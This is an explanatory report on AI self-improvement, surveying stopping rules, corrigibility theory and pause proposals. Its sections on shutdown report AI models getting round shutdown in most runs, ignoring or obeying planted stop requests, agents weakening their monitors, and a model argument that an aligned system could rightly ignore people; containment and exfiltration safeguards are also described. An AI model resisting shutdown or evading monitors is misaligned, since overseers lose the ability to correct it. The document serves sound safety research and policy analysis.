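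Suppose first that value has an upper limit. Set the best possible world at 1, and let each step close half of the remaining gap, so that V(n) = 1 − 2^(−n), which gives 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and so on. If e is 1%, the sixth step raises the value from 0.969 to 0.984. Allowing for the risk, that 0.984 is worth 0.975, which is still more than 0.969. The seventh step would reach 0.992, worth only 0.982 after allowing for the risk, which is less than the 0.984 the system already has. So the system should stop after step 6.

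Cutting the risk tenfold, to 0.1%, justifies only three more steps, and most of the gain comes from making the first six safer. Allowing for the chance of disaster along the way, starting from zero and stopping after step 6 has an expected value of about 0.927 at the higher risk and 0.978 at the lower. Continuing to step 9 at the lower risk raises that to 0.989.

Suppose that value doubles with every step. The rule becomes 2(1 − e) > 1, which holds whenever e is below one half, so the system should never stop. But anyone who follows the rule for long enough will almost certainly lose everything. At a risk of 49% per step, the chance of surviving ten steps is about 0.1%, yet the expected value is about 22% higher than at the start, because the few worlds that survive are worth 1,024 times as much.

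Between these extremes, each step might add the same amount of value. Total value then has no upper limit, but there is still a point at which the system should stop, because the gain from each step becomes a smaller and smaller share of the value it would be risking.

| Value after n steps | Stop after, at 1% risk per step | Stop after, at 0.1% risk per step | Stop after, if risk starts at 1% and doubles each step |
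|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − 2^(−n): each step closes half the gap | step 6 | step 9 | step 3 |
| n: each step adds the same amount | step 99 | step 999 | step 5 |
| 2^n: each step doubles the value | never | never | step 6 |

In the first two columns of results, the answer depends almost entirely on how quickly value runs out. The last column shows how much it also depends on whether the risk per step stays the same. If each successor is harder to check than the last, even someone who thinks value doubles at every step should stop after six steps. If the risk instead halved at every step, the total risk over an endless series would be only about 2%, and continuing would be worthwhile in all three rows. So whether self-improvement becomes safer as it continues matters as much as the value of what it produces.

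The model makes several other assumptions. It counts every failure as total, although a slightly misaligned successor might preserve some of the value. It treats stopping as safe, although a pandemic or a rival's AI could still destroy everything. The rule maximises expected value and so ignores how widely outcomes vary, whereas many people would refuse a 49% chance of extinction however large the possible gain. It also assumes that people know e. If the real risk is 10% and they think it is 1%, they take six steps when they should take three.

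"Never" is also an exaggeration, because physics limits how far improvement can go. Forethought's figure of 12 orders of magnitude for software is roughly 40 doublings. Even if value doubled along with software efficiency, it would stop growing after about 40 steps. If each step carried a 1% risk of failure, the chance of completing all 40 would be 67%.

### Does value run out?

Economists have studied this question using consumption. A utility function gives the amount of good that a given level of consumption does. It is bounded if that good approaches a ceiling as consumption grows, and unbounded if it rises without limit. In a standard family of these functions, a number called θ (theta) sets how fast extra consumption loses its value, and the function is bounded whenever θ is above 1. If θ is 2, and consumption starts at bare subsistence and doubles with each step, utility after n steps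 is 1 − 2^(−n), as in the first row of the table. If θ is 1, utility is logarithmic and every doubling adds the same amount, as in the second row.

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, used such functions to ask how much risk of extinction people would accept for the growth that AI might bring. In one example, described in SIEPR's *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, consumption grows 50-fold over 40 years while AI has a 1% chance of ending the world each year, for a total risk of about one in three. People with logarithmic utility would take that gamble. Jones found that people with θ of 2 or more are much more cautious, even if AI would bring a singularity, meaning infinite consumption in a finite time, because infinite consumption can't raise a bounded utility above its ceiling.

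Growiec and Prettner calculated the threshold for a single gamble. In their example, consumption grows at 30% a year with a well-aligned AI in charge and at 1.75% without one, but there is some chance that the AI is misaligned and kills everyone at once. Future welfare counts for 3% less each year. The highest risk worth taking depends on θ:

| θ | Utility | Highest risk of immediate extinction worth taking |
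|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | unbounded | anything short of certainty |
| 1 | unbounded (logarithmic) | about 45% |
| 1.5 | bounded | about 0.28% |
| 2 | bounded | about 0.001% |

The third figure comes from Growiec and Prettner's table of results, although their text misprints it as 0.0028%. Raising θ from 1 to 1.5 lowers the acceptable risk about 160-fold. Published estimates of θ fall on both sides of 1, but most are above it, which is why Growiec and Prettner prefer the cautious rows.

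Those estimates, however, come from how individuals behave when they save, work or take risks with their own income, and it isn't obvious that the same number should apply to a gamble with the whole species. Growiec and Prettner suspect that people should be more careful with the species, because when one person dies, others live on and have children, whereas extinction leaves nobody. Their numbers also depend on discounting. With logarithmic utility and the same 3% rate, a planner would accept growth that was certain to end in extinction as long as the end came at least 42 years later, which few people would call benevolent.

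Consumption may also be the wrong thing to measure. A second house does a family less good than the first, so the value of extra consumption probably does run out. But if what matters is the total number of good lives, twice the resources could support twice as many people, and the doubling model applies until the resources are gone. Someone who holds that view has far more reason to continue than someone who mainly wants the people now alive to be healthy and secure. An aligned system can't settle whether to continue through more calculation, because the answer depends on which view it should act on.

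### Three policies

Stopping permanently gives certainty, but how much it gives up depends on how much value is left to gain. After three steps in the bounded model, a system already has 0.875 of everything there is to gain, so stopping gives up at most 0.125. If value keeps doubling, stopping gives up almost everything. A permanent stop would also rule out using any better method of checking successors that people discovered later.

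Continuing without limit is hard to defend unless the risk falls quickly. At a constant 1% risk per step, the chance of survival drops to one half after 69 steps and to about 37% after 100. In the bounded model, 99.9% of the value arrives within ten steps, so later steps would add risk for almost no gain. Somebody who thinks that value keeps doubling could accept the odds in theory, but would be risking the lives of everybody who disagrees.

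The remaining policy is to take each step only once it passes a check. Starting from step 3 in the bounded model, suppose that checking cuts the risk of each step from 1% to 0.1%. Going on to step 9 then gives an expected value of about 0.992, against 0.955 for the best that unchecked steps can do and 0.875 for stopping at once. Salib expects a prudent AI to do this by itself, pausing until it can align its successor. Checking causes delay, but if value is bounded, the delay seems to matter little unless people are dying in the meantime of things the next system could cure.

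All of this depends on whether anyone can build a check that works. Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, built one for a much more limited kind of self-improvement. In their experiments, an AI agent keeps the same underlying model but rewrites its own prompts, memory, tools and ways of working. The obvious rule, accepting any change that raises the agent's score on a set of test questions, is unreliable because scores vary by luck and an agent that learns repeatedly from the same questions will find changes that help only on those questions. Under that rule, about 46% of the changes the agent accepted had made it worse, and early gains sometimes disappeared in later rounds.

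Gao and colleagues' alternative tests each change through a series of bets. Before each test, the system chooses an error level, which uses part of a limited budget for mistakes and sets how much evidence it will require. It starts with a stake of 1 and bets, question by question, that the new version isn't unacceptably worse than the old one. If the new version is unacceptably worse, the stake won't grow on average, so a large stake is good evidence that the change is safe. At an error level of 5%, for example, the system accepts the change only when the stake reaches 20. A correction makes the test harder to pass on questions the system has used before.

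With this rule, only 2.8% of accepted changes made the agent worse. The final improvement averaged 24.8 percentage points, the largest of any method compared, so careful checking did not reduce performance in this setting. The tests covered reading comprehension and programming, where a program can mark every answer, but no such test exists for whether a successor's goals still match what people want.

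The guarantee would also be too weak for a superintelligence. It limits the average share of accepted changes that are bad. With a limit of 5%, up to five of every 100 accepted changes could be bad on average. That is fine if someone can undo them, but not if any one of them could be fatal. A stricter test would limit the chance of accepting even one bad change, but Gao and colleagues chose not to use one because such tests also reject many good changes.

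## Would a self-improving system let people stop it?

Checking each new version of a system helps only if people can stop the system when a check fails. They could switch it off, or leave it running but halt its improvement. In the second case, a system that manages a hospital's waiting lists would keep managing them but build no successor.

Switching a system off is cruder than halting its improvement, but it is easier to define and verify. To halt improvement, people need a rule about what counts as improvement, since a system forbidden to train a new model might still rewrite its own tools or run more copies of itself. They also have to monitor the system for as long as it runs. If it ignores the halt, they can enforce it only by switching the system off, so most of the theory is about the off switch.

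Salib argues that a system that can't align its successor has reason to accept a halt to its own improvement. That reason doesn't extend to being switched off, least of all to make way for a better model, so a system might accept a halt and still resist shutdown.

### Why most goals favour staying on

Stuart Russell illustrates the point with a robot told to fetch coffee. The robot would have a reason to avoid its off switch, even with no fear of death, if it understood that it couldn't deliver the coffee once it was off.

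Alexander Turner and colleagues gave the idea a mathematical form in 2021. In one of their examples, which *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) describes, an agent can enter a room on the left, enter a room on the right, or shut down for good. Only the rooms lead on to other places. If the agent could end up in any of four places, including shutdown, and its goal is equally likely to favour each, there is a three in four chance that it has a reason to stay on. With 100 places, the chance is 99 in 100.

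That argument relies on counting possible goals, but training doesn't pick goals at random. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, raises this objection to a later theorem by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar, which assumes that every goal consistent with the training data is equally likely. If so, training would give no guidance about new situations. Thorstad replies that someone who has never seen an unattended albino snake still knows not to steal it, because they already know not to steal. Language models generalise in a similar way, so a model that has learned to honour requests to stop will probably honour many unfamiliar ones too.

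Thorstad also notes that a system can have many goals, and staying on may serve one while harming the rest. Thorstad's dog would rather eat the disgusting things it finds on walks, but it drops them when told to. A system that cares about people's wishes could likewise prefer to stay on in general but prefer to switch off once somebody asks, especially if they warn of a catastrophe. How strongly it prefers to switch off when asked depends on how much it trusts people's judgement compared with its own.

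### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models that trust with a robot that wants what is best for the person in charge but isn't sure what that is. The robot has a plan and three options. It can act at once without consulting the person, switch itself off, or defer by announcing the plan and letting the person allow it or switch the robot off.

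Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60% chance that the plan is worth +10 to the person and a 40% chance that it is worth −20. Switching off is worth 0. The other options are worth:

Acting: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2

Deferring to a faultless person: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Deferring is the robot's best option because the person's choice carries information about the plan. A person who never makes mistakes switches the robot off only when the plan is bad, and a robot that wants what is best for that person loses nothing by allowing it. This holds however confident the robot is, so it never has a reason to disable the switch.

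People make mistakes, though. Let m be the chance that the person makes the wrong choice, by blocking a good plan or allowing a bad one. (In the original model, people err mostly when little is at stake, but a constant rate keeps the arithmetic simple.) Deferring is now worth 6 − 14m, which is better than switching off as long as m is below 43%.

If the robot is 95% sure that the plan is good, acting is worth 8.5 and deferring is worth 9.5 − 10.5m, where m is the fraction of the time that people err. Deferring is therefore better only if people err less than about 9.5% of the time.

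| How sure the robot is that the plan is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring to a faultless person | Deferring is best while people err less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 | 43% |
| 80% | 4 | 8 | 33% |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 9.5% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 99.9% | 9.97 | 9.99 | 0.2% |

Self-improvement moves a system down this table. A more capable system predicts the results of its plans better, so it becomes more confident in them, often rightly. Its plans also get harder for people to judge, so people make more mistakes about them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible for the car to show the child a big red off switch. An aligned superintelligence could come to see adults much as the car sees the toddler, and by the logic of the game it would be right to ignore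 them.

Designers could try to keep the system unsure what people want. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when people are imperfect, a robot will leave its off switch alone only if it has some of this uncertainty. But uncertainty doesn't guarantee that it will, and too much makes the robot useless because it keeps waiting for permission. The loss from waiting also grows with the number of actions the system can choose from.

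Designers also can't rely on keeping people better informed to make an AI defer to them. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), the person and the AI each know things the other doesn't, and giving either side more information can make the AI defer more or less. The original game also leaves out other ways for the robot to learn what people want. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admit that if there are any, a robot might disable its switch, find out whether its plan is good, and then decide whether to go ahead.

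All of this assumes the robot wants what is best for the person. The person's judgement of a plan is not useful to a misaligned system.

### Building a system that accepts correction

If a self-improving system had the wrong goals, people would need it to be corrigible, meaning that it would accept correction anyway. According to *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015), such a system must let people change it or turn it off, and must not deceive or manipulate them. It should repair broken safety measures, or at least report the damage. It must also preserve people's ability to correct it as it modifies itself and builds new systems.

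They tried to meet these requirements in an agent that maximises a score. The agent earns points for doing its job, or for shutting down if somebody presses a button. Suppose it expects 10 points from the job. If shutting down earns 4, the agent will sacrifice some of its work to keep people from pressing the button. If shutting down earns 15, it will try to get them to press it, perhaps by doing something alarming. Only a shutdown score of 10 removes both incentives, and that number has to change whenever the agent's expected score from the job changes.

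Stuart Armstrong's solution was to compensate the agent whenever somebody presses the button, giving it whatever it would have expected if nobody had. This makes the agent indifferent to the button, but also leads it to plan as if nobody will ever press it. Suppose a coin toss will bring the agent 10 points on heads and nothing on tails. If it only watches, it expects 5. But it could build a device that presses the button on tails. The button would then stay unpressed only on heads, so the agent values this plan at 10 and builds the device. It might similarly take wild gambles and arrange to be shut down whenever one failed.

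An indifferent agent also won't make even a small effort to keep its creations stoppable. Soares and colleagues imagine one writing the software for heavy machinery on a building site. If making the machines respond to the shutdown signal takes an extra minute, the agent skips that step because it plans as though the signal will never come. It would build a successor without an off switch for the same reason.

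### Thornley's theorems and a proposed remedy

Thornley's *The shutdown problem* (2024) proves three theorems that cover many more kinds of agent. Under some innocuous-looking conditions, an agent that prefers the outcome in which nobody presses the shutdown button will try to prevent the press, and one that prefers the outcome in which somebody does will try to cause it. So a safe agent should have no preference between the two.

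It is hard to make an agent useful while keeping it neutral about when it is stopped. Suppose an agent prefers discovering more facts to fewer, and can have a short or a long life with 0 to 5 discoveries in either. There are 36 ways to pair a short life with a long one. If the agent has no preference between a short life with three discoveries and a long life with three, it must prefer a short life with four to that long life. Each short life can therefore tie with at most one long life, so the agent has a preference in at least 30 of the 36 pairs.

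Patience makes the problem worse. An agent that will accept less now for more later will, in some cases, also accept less now to control the shutdown button later. The more patient the agent is, the more it will give up for that control, and an agent has to be patient to be useful.

Thornley suggests avoiding the theorems by dropping the assumption that an agent always either prefers one of two options or finds them exactly equal. People sometimes do neither. Someone torn between two careers may remain torn when one of them offers an extra $100 a year, which would have settled the matter if the careers had been exactly equal. Thornley proposes agents that rank lives of the same length but are torn in this way between lives of different lengths. Such an agent would do its job as well as it could for however long it ran, and would not give anything up to run for longer.

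In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) trained agents to behave this way by cutting the reward each time they repeated a choice of lifespan. The agents learned to choose the length roughly at random and then do good work in the time they had. The researchers then asked four small language models a kind of question that was not in their training. In one question, a model writing a legal brief could get a better chance of running longer by accepting a lower score for the brief, no matter when shutdown came.

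*Towards Shutdownable Agents*, whose results were corrected in October 2026, reports that models with ordinary training took such deals in 86 to 98% of answers. The special training cut this by 5 to 20 percentage points, and by 17 to 27 points when there was little to gain. On the main test, all four models still took the deal most of the time. The questions were hypothetical and involved no real switch.

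Thorstad objects that an agent with no preference about how long it runs will pass up the longer run half the time, even when the extra time would let it achieve far more. The trained models scored almost perfectly on usefulness, but their score leaves out this loss because it compares their work only with the best possible work in the time they chose. Thornley has argued that such agents would still be useful in practice, and the researchers plan to test this claim.

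Goldstein (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, defends the opposite approach of giving an AI the final goal of shutting down. The AI would do useful work only to get people to switch it off. If it escaped their control, it would turn itself off instead of doing harm. It might also manipulate people into switching it off, like the agent that earns 15 points for shutdown, but Goldstein thinks this problem is less serious than it looks.

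### What current models do when people tell them to stop

Today's models don't maximise a known score, so the theorems apply to them only loosely. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of mathematics problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable (o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4) got round the shutdown in 88 to 95% of runs. Telling the models to allow the shutdown cut the rate to 2% or less for o3 and GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Thorstad points out that a team at Google DeepMind removed the resistance in three leading models by explaining more clearly how to comply, which suggests that confusion about conflicting instructions caused much of the resistance.

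Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, ran a broader test on seven newer models. They inserted a request to stop into the records of coding tasks and let the models verify it by checking a signature. Models failed to comply in 0.8%, 3.6% and 1.4% of cases across the three sets of tasks. The open model Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest failure rate, at 11.7%. Some models carried on even after confirming the signature, often to finish the task. In most failures on the two benchmark sets, the model issued the next command without refusing, so a monitor that looked only for refusals would have missed them.

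Anthropic's Fable 5 ignored 23% of the stop requests on one set of tasks without the signature check, and none with it. When the researchers hid fake requests in files that the models were reading, Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed 26 of 32, and Fable 5 obeyed one. A stop order therefore needs a way to prove where it came from. Otherwise, a system has to choose between ignoring its operators and obeying impostors. But these were ordinary coding jobs in which the models had little to lose by stopping, so the low rates are weak evidence about a system with long-term plans and the ability to carry them out.

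### Would successors accept it too?

A successor may not keep its predecessor's goals or willingness to stop. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) argues that an advanced agent will usually build only helpers that it can stop, even if this takes some extra resources, so that it can give them new tasks when its plans change. But this gives control to the agent, not to the people above it. People could still stop the helpers by ordering the agent to stop, but only if it passed the order on and the helpers obeyed. This is least likely when the helper is a successor, which is designed to be more capable than its builder.

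Thornley's proposal doesn't guarantee that people could stop an agent's successors either. In a reply to a question about the work on trained agents, one of the researchers concedes that the agents would create helpers if this seemed worthwhile for every possible lifespan. The researcher adds that exact copies would inherit the lack of preference about shutdown, and that people would probably notice what such an agent was doing, because it wouldn't give up anything to hide it. The first point helps little if the successor is a newly trained model, and the second depends on people watching closely enough.

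*Human Control* (2023) counts a system as shut down only when any agents it has created have shut down too. By that standard, a system that has released agents it can't stop can no longer shut down, even if somebody unplugs the computer it runs on.

### Should a fully aligned system accept it?

The toddler example suggests that a system that really wants what people want should sometimes overrule them. A mistaken shutdown could do harm, and anyone who holds the switch can use it, including a thief or a dictator. Shutting down can also be dangerous. A system halfway through putting up a building might have to keep control of the cranes for a while. Soares and colleagues point out that an agent ordered to stay stoppable above all else could waste enormous resources checking and rechecking that it could still be stopped.

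But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that even a system that knows exactly what people want might lack information they have, and so choose a course they know to be disastrous. Thornley adds that people's wants may change. A system aligned with their current wants might keep serving those after they changed their minds, and an off switch would let them replace it.

People also can't be certain that a system is aligned, since a misaligned one could give the same assurances. Suppose an aligned system that always accepts the switch loses 1% of the value it could have produced, because people sometimes stop it by mistake. Suppose also that a misaligned system destroys everything if it can't be stopped, and that a working switch would prevent this. Then accepting the switch is the better policy whenever the chance of misalignment is above about 1%. An aligned system could follow the same reasoning,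 and would want all systems that look like it, including itself, to be stoppable.

The case for a system letting people stop it is strongest when they want to halt only its self-improvement. The system can keep doing its current work, so an unnecessary halt mostly delays benefits, while a successor with the wrong goals might be impossible to undo.

### Chips, power and time to notice

If a system won't let people stop it, they have to cut off the chips or electricity it needs to run. Both come from buildings that people can find and disconnect. Training a leading model takes far more chips than running a single copy, so a successor is easiest to stop before its training is finished.

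Software improvements weaken that advantage. If the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability keeps falling about sixfold a year, a training run that needs 100,000 chips today will need about 2,800 in two years. A finished model is also a file that can be copied, and once copies are running in several countries, closing one data centre no longer stops the system.

People might also depend on the system too much to stop it. A hospital that has replaced its scheduling staff with an AI system can't suddenly switch it off without harming patients, and the harm would be much worse if the system ran a country's power grid or food supply. A capable system also wouldn't need to disable its off switch if it could persuade the people in charge not to use it.

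Even people who are willing to stop a system have to notice a problem in time. If they take two weeks to investigate a warning and reach a decision, software improving sixfold a year gets about 7% more efficient in that time. At ten times that pace, its efficiency doubles. Conitzer doubts that people could stay involved in rapid self-improvement even if the AI tried to help them, because events might move too fast and the judgements might be too complex. In 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had weakened the systems meant to monitor them.

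A crisis would make it even harder to work out what was happening. In one exercise on RAND's *Infinite Potential* platform, participants played senior American officials responding to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. They needed to know who or what was behind the attack before they could settle on an international response.

Michael Vermeer, also of RAND, examined what the United States could do alone and at short notice against a rogue AI that had already spread around the world. The options were to shut down the global internet, to set off a nuclear weapon high in the atmosphere so that the electromagnetic pulse would disable electronics, or to release specialised AI tools to fight the rogue AI. The first two would do enormous damage to everybody else, and the third would require people to trust another AI.

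## Where could the line be drawn, and what would a pause there achieve?

Shutting down the internet to stop a rogue AI would be ruinous. Stopping earlier would do far less damage, but people would have to agree on a line that developers may not cross and have some way to tell when a developer was close to it.

Toby Ord prefers a moratorium, which lasts until people decide there is a good case for lifting it, to a pause, which ends by default. He hasn't settled where to draw the line, but his candidates are a ceiling on capability, a limit on yearly gains, and a limit on how much computing power or AI output developers may use for AI research done by AI. Other proposals would cap the computing power used to train a model or limit how much a system may do without human involvement.

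### A cap on training compute

A limit on the size of training runs is the easiest line to enforce. The size of a run depends on how many chips it uses and for how long, so a developer knows beforehand whether it will cross the line, and an inspector can count chips without understanding the model. Barnett (2025) describes proposals under which developers would have to report runs above a threshold, let others monitor them, or perhaps forgo them.

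Training compute is a poor guide to ability. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that most of the recent growth in capability had come from better algorithms. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. American lawmakers have used that threshold to pick out models that need special rules, but a ban on models above it would have allowed some of the most capable systems in the world. Kaplan added that outsiders had usually overestimated the compute used, so they often can't tell which side of such a line a model is on.

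Even a well-placed cap on computation loosens every year. Ho and colleagues estimate a sixfold yearly gain from software, so regulators would have to divide the cap by six each year to hold ability constant. After five years, a cap of 10^26 operations would be down to about 1.3 × 10^22, roughly what one high-end AI chip from 2023 can do in a year, and no inspector could find every such chip.

Computing power still matters, though. Kaplan calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, since researchers need it to discover better algorithms. So it may make more sense to limit the total number of chips a company uses for research than to limit its largest single run.

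### Ceilings and speed limits

A capability ceiling targets the abilities that people worry about. Regulators could, for example, forbid any system that can run an AI research project from start to finish. But developers can only test a model once it is at least partly trained, and by then somebody might steal it. A model that recognises the test might also deliberately underperform. And models reach the maximum score on most benchmarks within years or even months, as Ho and colleagues point out, so officials would have to keep rewriting a ceiling defined as a score.

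Jakub Pachocki has proposed a ceiling that developers could check during training. Companies would agree on common limits based on perplexity, the measure behind OpenAI's loss curve, and other measurements. They would not cross the limits until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. According to The Business Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, endorsed the idea, but Pachocki did not say what the first limit should be or when it would start. The other measurements would be important, because a limit on perplexity alone would barely have distinguished GPT-4 from GPT-5.2.

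A speed limit would be harder still to set, because it needs a unit of progress. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, compares AI ability with temperature. One more degree Celsius is always the same amount hotter, but nobody has a scale on which one more point is always the same amount more capable. Each benchmark measures something related to ability and may distort it. A law that allowed "ten points a year" would therefore permit a large step in one year and a small one in the next, and nobody could tell them apart.

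A company accused of improving its AI too quickly could choose the measure of progress that best supports its case. One of Epoch AI's four measures showed no acceleration, and METR's figure for Anthropic varied greatly with the method.

A speed limit also just postpones the choice of where to stop. At half the pace, developers take twice as long to reach any given level. The delay may still be worthwhile, because governments and safety researchers can use the extra time.

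### Limits on AI doing the research

Some proposals would draw the line at AI's ability to speed up AI progress. Davidson (2025), in *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress*, wants companies to treat this as a dangerous capability in its own right, watch for early signs of it, and pause when they see them unless they already have the necessary protections.

In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues would rather redirect AI research than halt it. Governments would set thresholds for when automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks. Beyond a threshold, companies would have an incentive to move resources out of the riskiest research and into making automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI. Fist and colleagues aren't certain that this would do more good than harm, and for now they mainly recommend preparing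 for it.

Anthropic already publishes some of the numbers that such a rule would need. In one week of July 2026, safety work used 6% of the company's computing power for AI research and development, and 12% of the portion directed by AI agents, according to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026). A rule could require a minimum share for safety or set a maximum for agents working on capabilities. But companies would classify their own work, and a better training method can count as either safety or capability research. Ord's limit on AI output has a different weakness. If agents learn to get twice as much done with the same output, the research doubles and the company stays within the limit.

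Outsiders also have to see the evidence. According to ETV Bharat, Sam McCandlish explained that Anthropic redacted parts of METR's report because saying exactly what drives the speed-up could give others a roadmap for going faster. That worry is reasonable and applies to almost any outside check on this kind of line.

Anthropic's early-warning line, a "dramatic acceleration" of its research, shows how hard it is to notice a crossing in time. In August 2026 the company said it was just short of the line. In November Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted by Mowshowitz, judged from METR's report and Anthropic's policy that the company seemed to have already crossed it. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

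A limit on autonomy would let AI do research as long as people directed it. Close direction would be hard with many agents. Anthropic had more than 30,000 research and engineering agents running at the same time on its internal platform. Automatic monitors checked more than a billion of their decisions and blocked about one in 47,000. A person who spent one minute on each decision would need more than 8,000 working years, so people could only approve general instructions and let the agents fill in the rest. Autonomy also depends on how people run a model. A programmer can turn a chatbot that waits for questions into an agent by writing a short program that keeps sending it back to work.

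### Systems that stop short of a general agent

If autonomy is hard to limit afterwards, developers could build systems that never have much of it. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for early work on nanotechnology, set out one version in a 2019 report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He expected AI to arrive as a large collection of separate services, such as translating, designing chips, proving theorems and developing new services. Together they could do anything a superintelligence could, but no single system would need long-term goals of its own.

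Drexler's services could still improve themselves, because the ones that develop new services can also improve existing ones. So the design limits the kind of system people build, but not how capable it can become. Its weak point is that customers like to hand over whole jobs. A planning program that decides which services to call to do one behaves much like the general agent Drexler hoped to avoid, and AI companies now sell such agents.

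In the 2025 essay Keep the Future Human, Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who helped found the Future of Life Institute, draws the line using autonomy, generality (how many kinds of task a system can handle) and intelligence (how well it handles them). A driverless car is autonomous and good at its job but does only one job, while a chatbot can be clever about almost everything but waits for a person to ask. Aguirre objects to combining all three properties at or above the level of top human experts. He would enforce the limit partly through caps on computing power, which face the same problem of sinking thresholds. Companies have also moved a long way towards combining all three since the essay appeared, so the rule would now restrict products people already use.

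Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern deep learning, and several colleagues went further in 2025 and proposed a system with no goals. One part of their "Scientist AI" comes up with theories to explain what the system observes. Another part uses those theories to answer questions, giving a probability with each answer, but the system does not act. People could use it for science or as a guard on other systems. If an AI agent running a hospital pharmacy tried to place an unusual order, the Scientist AI would estimate the chance of serious harm, and a simple program would block the order if that chance was too high.

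Someone can make Bengio's predictor part of an agent by repeatedly asking it which action is most likely to achieve a given aim and carrying out the answer. His design therefore makes great capability possible without an agent, but it can't make everyone use it that way. Nobody knows yet whether developers can train a very capable predictor that has no goals.

Weston and Foerster of Meta, in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (2025), propose keeping people in the research. They think developers should train AI specifically to do research with humans, from choosing the problem to analysing the errors, and test how well it does so. They argue that this would be both faster and safer than full automation. They note that past breakthroughs took people a lot of effort and many dead ends, and often involved new data and new methods arriving together, so AI that collaborates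 better should help people find the next one sooner.

That may well hold while people still contribute something the AI lacks. But Weston and Foerster themselves expect AI to overtake people in more and more respects, and expect their approach to produce a superintelligence that can improve itself. Their proposal therefore describes how to reach superintelligence, and people would be under pressure to leave the loop as soon as they were slowing it down.

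### Plan A's ceiling

The most detailed proposal for a pause is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, which appeared in July 2026. Its authors include Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and the project also produced *AI 2027*. The new scenario describes "Plan A", which the group recommends but does not predict. Without the plan, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 in the scenario. With it, it arrives in 2040. ITmedia's *「AIがもたらす破滅の回避には米中合意が必要」 レポートが描く人類とAIの生存戦略* gives the main dates:

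| Years | What happens in the scenario |
|---|---|
| 2029 | The United States and China agree to stop developing new models for a time, while people go on using the existing ones |
| 2030–2035 | Under a consortium of most of the world's countries, AI rises in stages to the level of top human experts |
| 2035–2039 | The ceiling stays where it is while researchers work on alignment |
| From 2040 | Governments loosen the limits, provided that they have confirmed the systems are safe |

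Under the agreement, both countries raise the ceiling together and at the same rate, private companies go on training the models, and everybody in the world can use the results. The agreement depends on each side being able to check the other's data centres. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander explains the reasoning behind the ceiling. He wrote parts of the scenario but speaks only for himself.

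The consortium also tries to get most of the improvement from bigger training runs, because it can see and control those, whereas a better algorithm is an idea anybody can copy. If Kaplan is right about recent years, this would reverse how AI has been improving.

A pause at this level would hardly feel like one, because in the scenario AI does about 85% of the work by 2035 and the economy doubles every year. Kokotajlo told Semafor that the group are "not exactly de-growthers", and that people who want the growth need to avoid the risks that come with it.

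### Why stop at top human experts?

Pausing when AIs are about as able as the best human experts is a compromise between keeping them containable and making them capable enough to do the work people need. Such AIs would still be fairly similar to today's, so methods that mostly work now might mostly work on them. Alexander expects alignment to worsen gradually as systems become more capable, because they will scheme more coherently and face more choices unlike anything in their training. At the level of top experts, only some of this decline would have happened.

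If alignment failed, containment would be the fallback. The AIs would work in data centres where guards search visitors for storage devices, AIs from other companies and countries watch everything, and people review whatever looks suspicious. Developers would keep the models' written reasoning readable and deliberately make some misaligned models, under strict conditions, to see how close those models could come to escaping. Alexander accepts that none of this would contain a superintelligence.

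One safeguard is a network connection so slow that copying a model out would take decades. If copying a ten-terabyte model must take 20 years, the connection can carry about 16 kilobytes a second, a little over twice the speed of a 1990s modem. A research site might manage with that. But a site sending text to ten million people, at 200 characters a second each, would send out ten terabytes in less than an hour and a half. Sites that serve the public would have to rely on inspecting their outgoing data instead.

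An AI stopped at a lower ceiling would be safer to contain but would give less help with alignment. Kokotajlo doubts that human researchers alone could solve alignment in a decade, but finds it plausible that a billion honest AI researchers, each thinking a hundred times as fast as a person, could do it in a few years. Alexander hopes that tens of billions of researcher-years might lead to a new, more mathematical kind of AI that people can prove things about.

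These totals probably overstate what the researchers could do, since copies of a few models share blind spots. The AIs would also have to be trustworthy for their alignment research to be very useful. Plan A therefore starts with work that people can check, and uses it to make the AIs honest enough for the harder parts. Whether that early stage succeeds matters more than the number of researchers.

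### Why the pause can't last for ever

The authors think a pause can last only a limited time, and Alexander gives three main reasons. The first is that agreements break down. The START and New START treaties on nuclear weapons lasted a few decades between them, but Russia suspended New START in 2023 and it expired in 2026. The nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years.

Hidden chips are another reason. The AI Futures Project expects inspectors to find about 98.5% of existing AI chips. A government that hid the other 1.5% could run a secret project, which the group calculates would need somewhat more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion.

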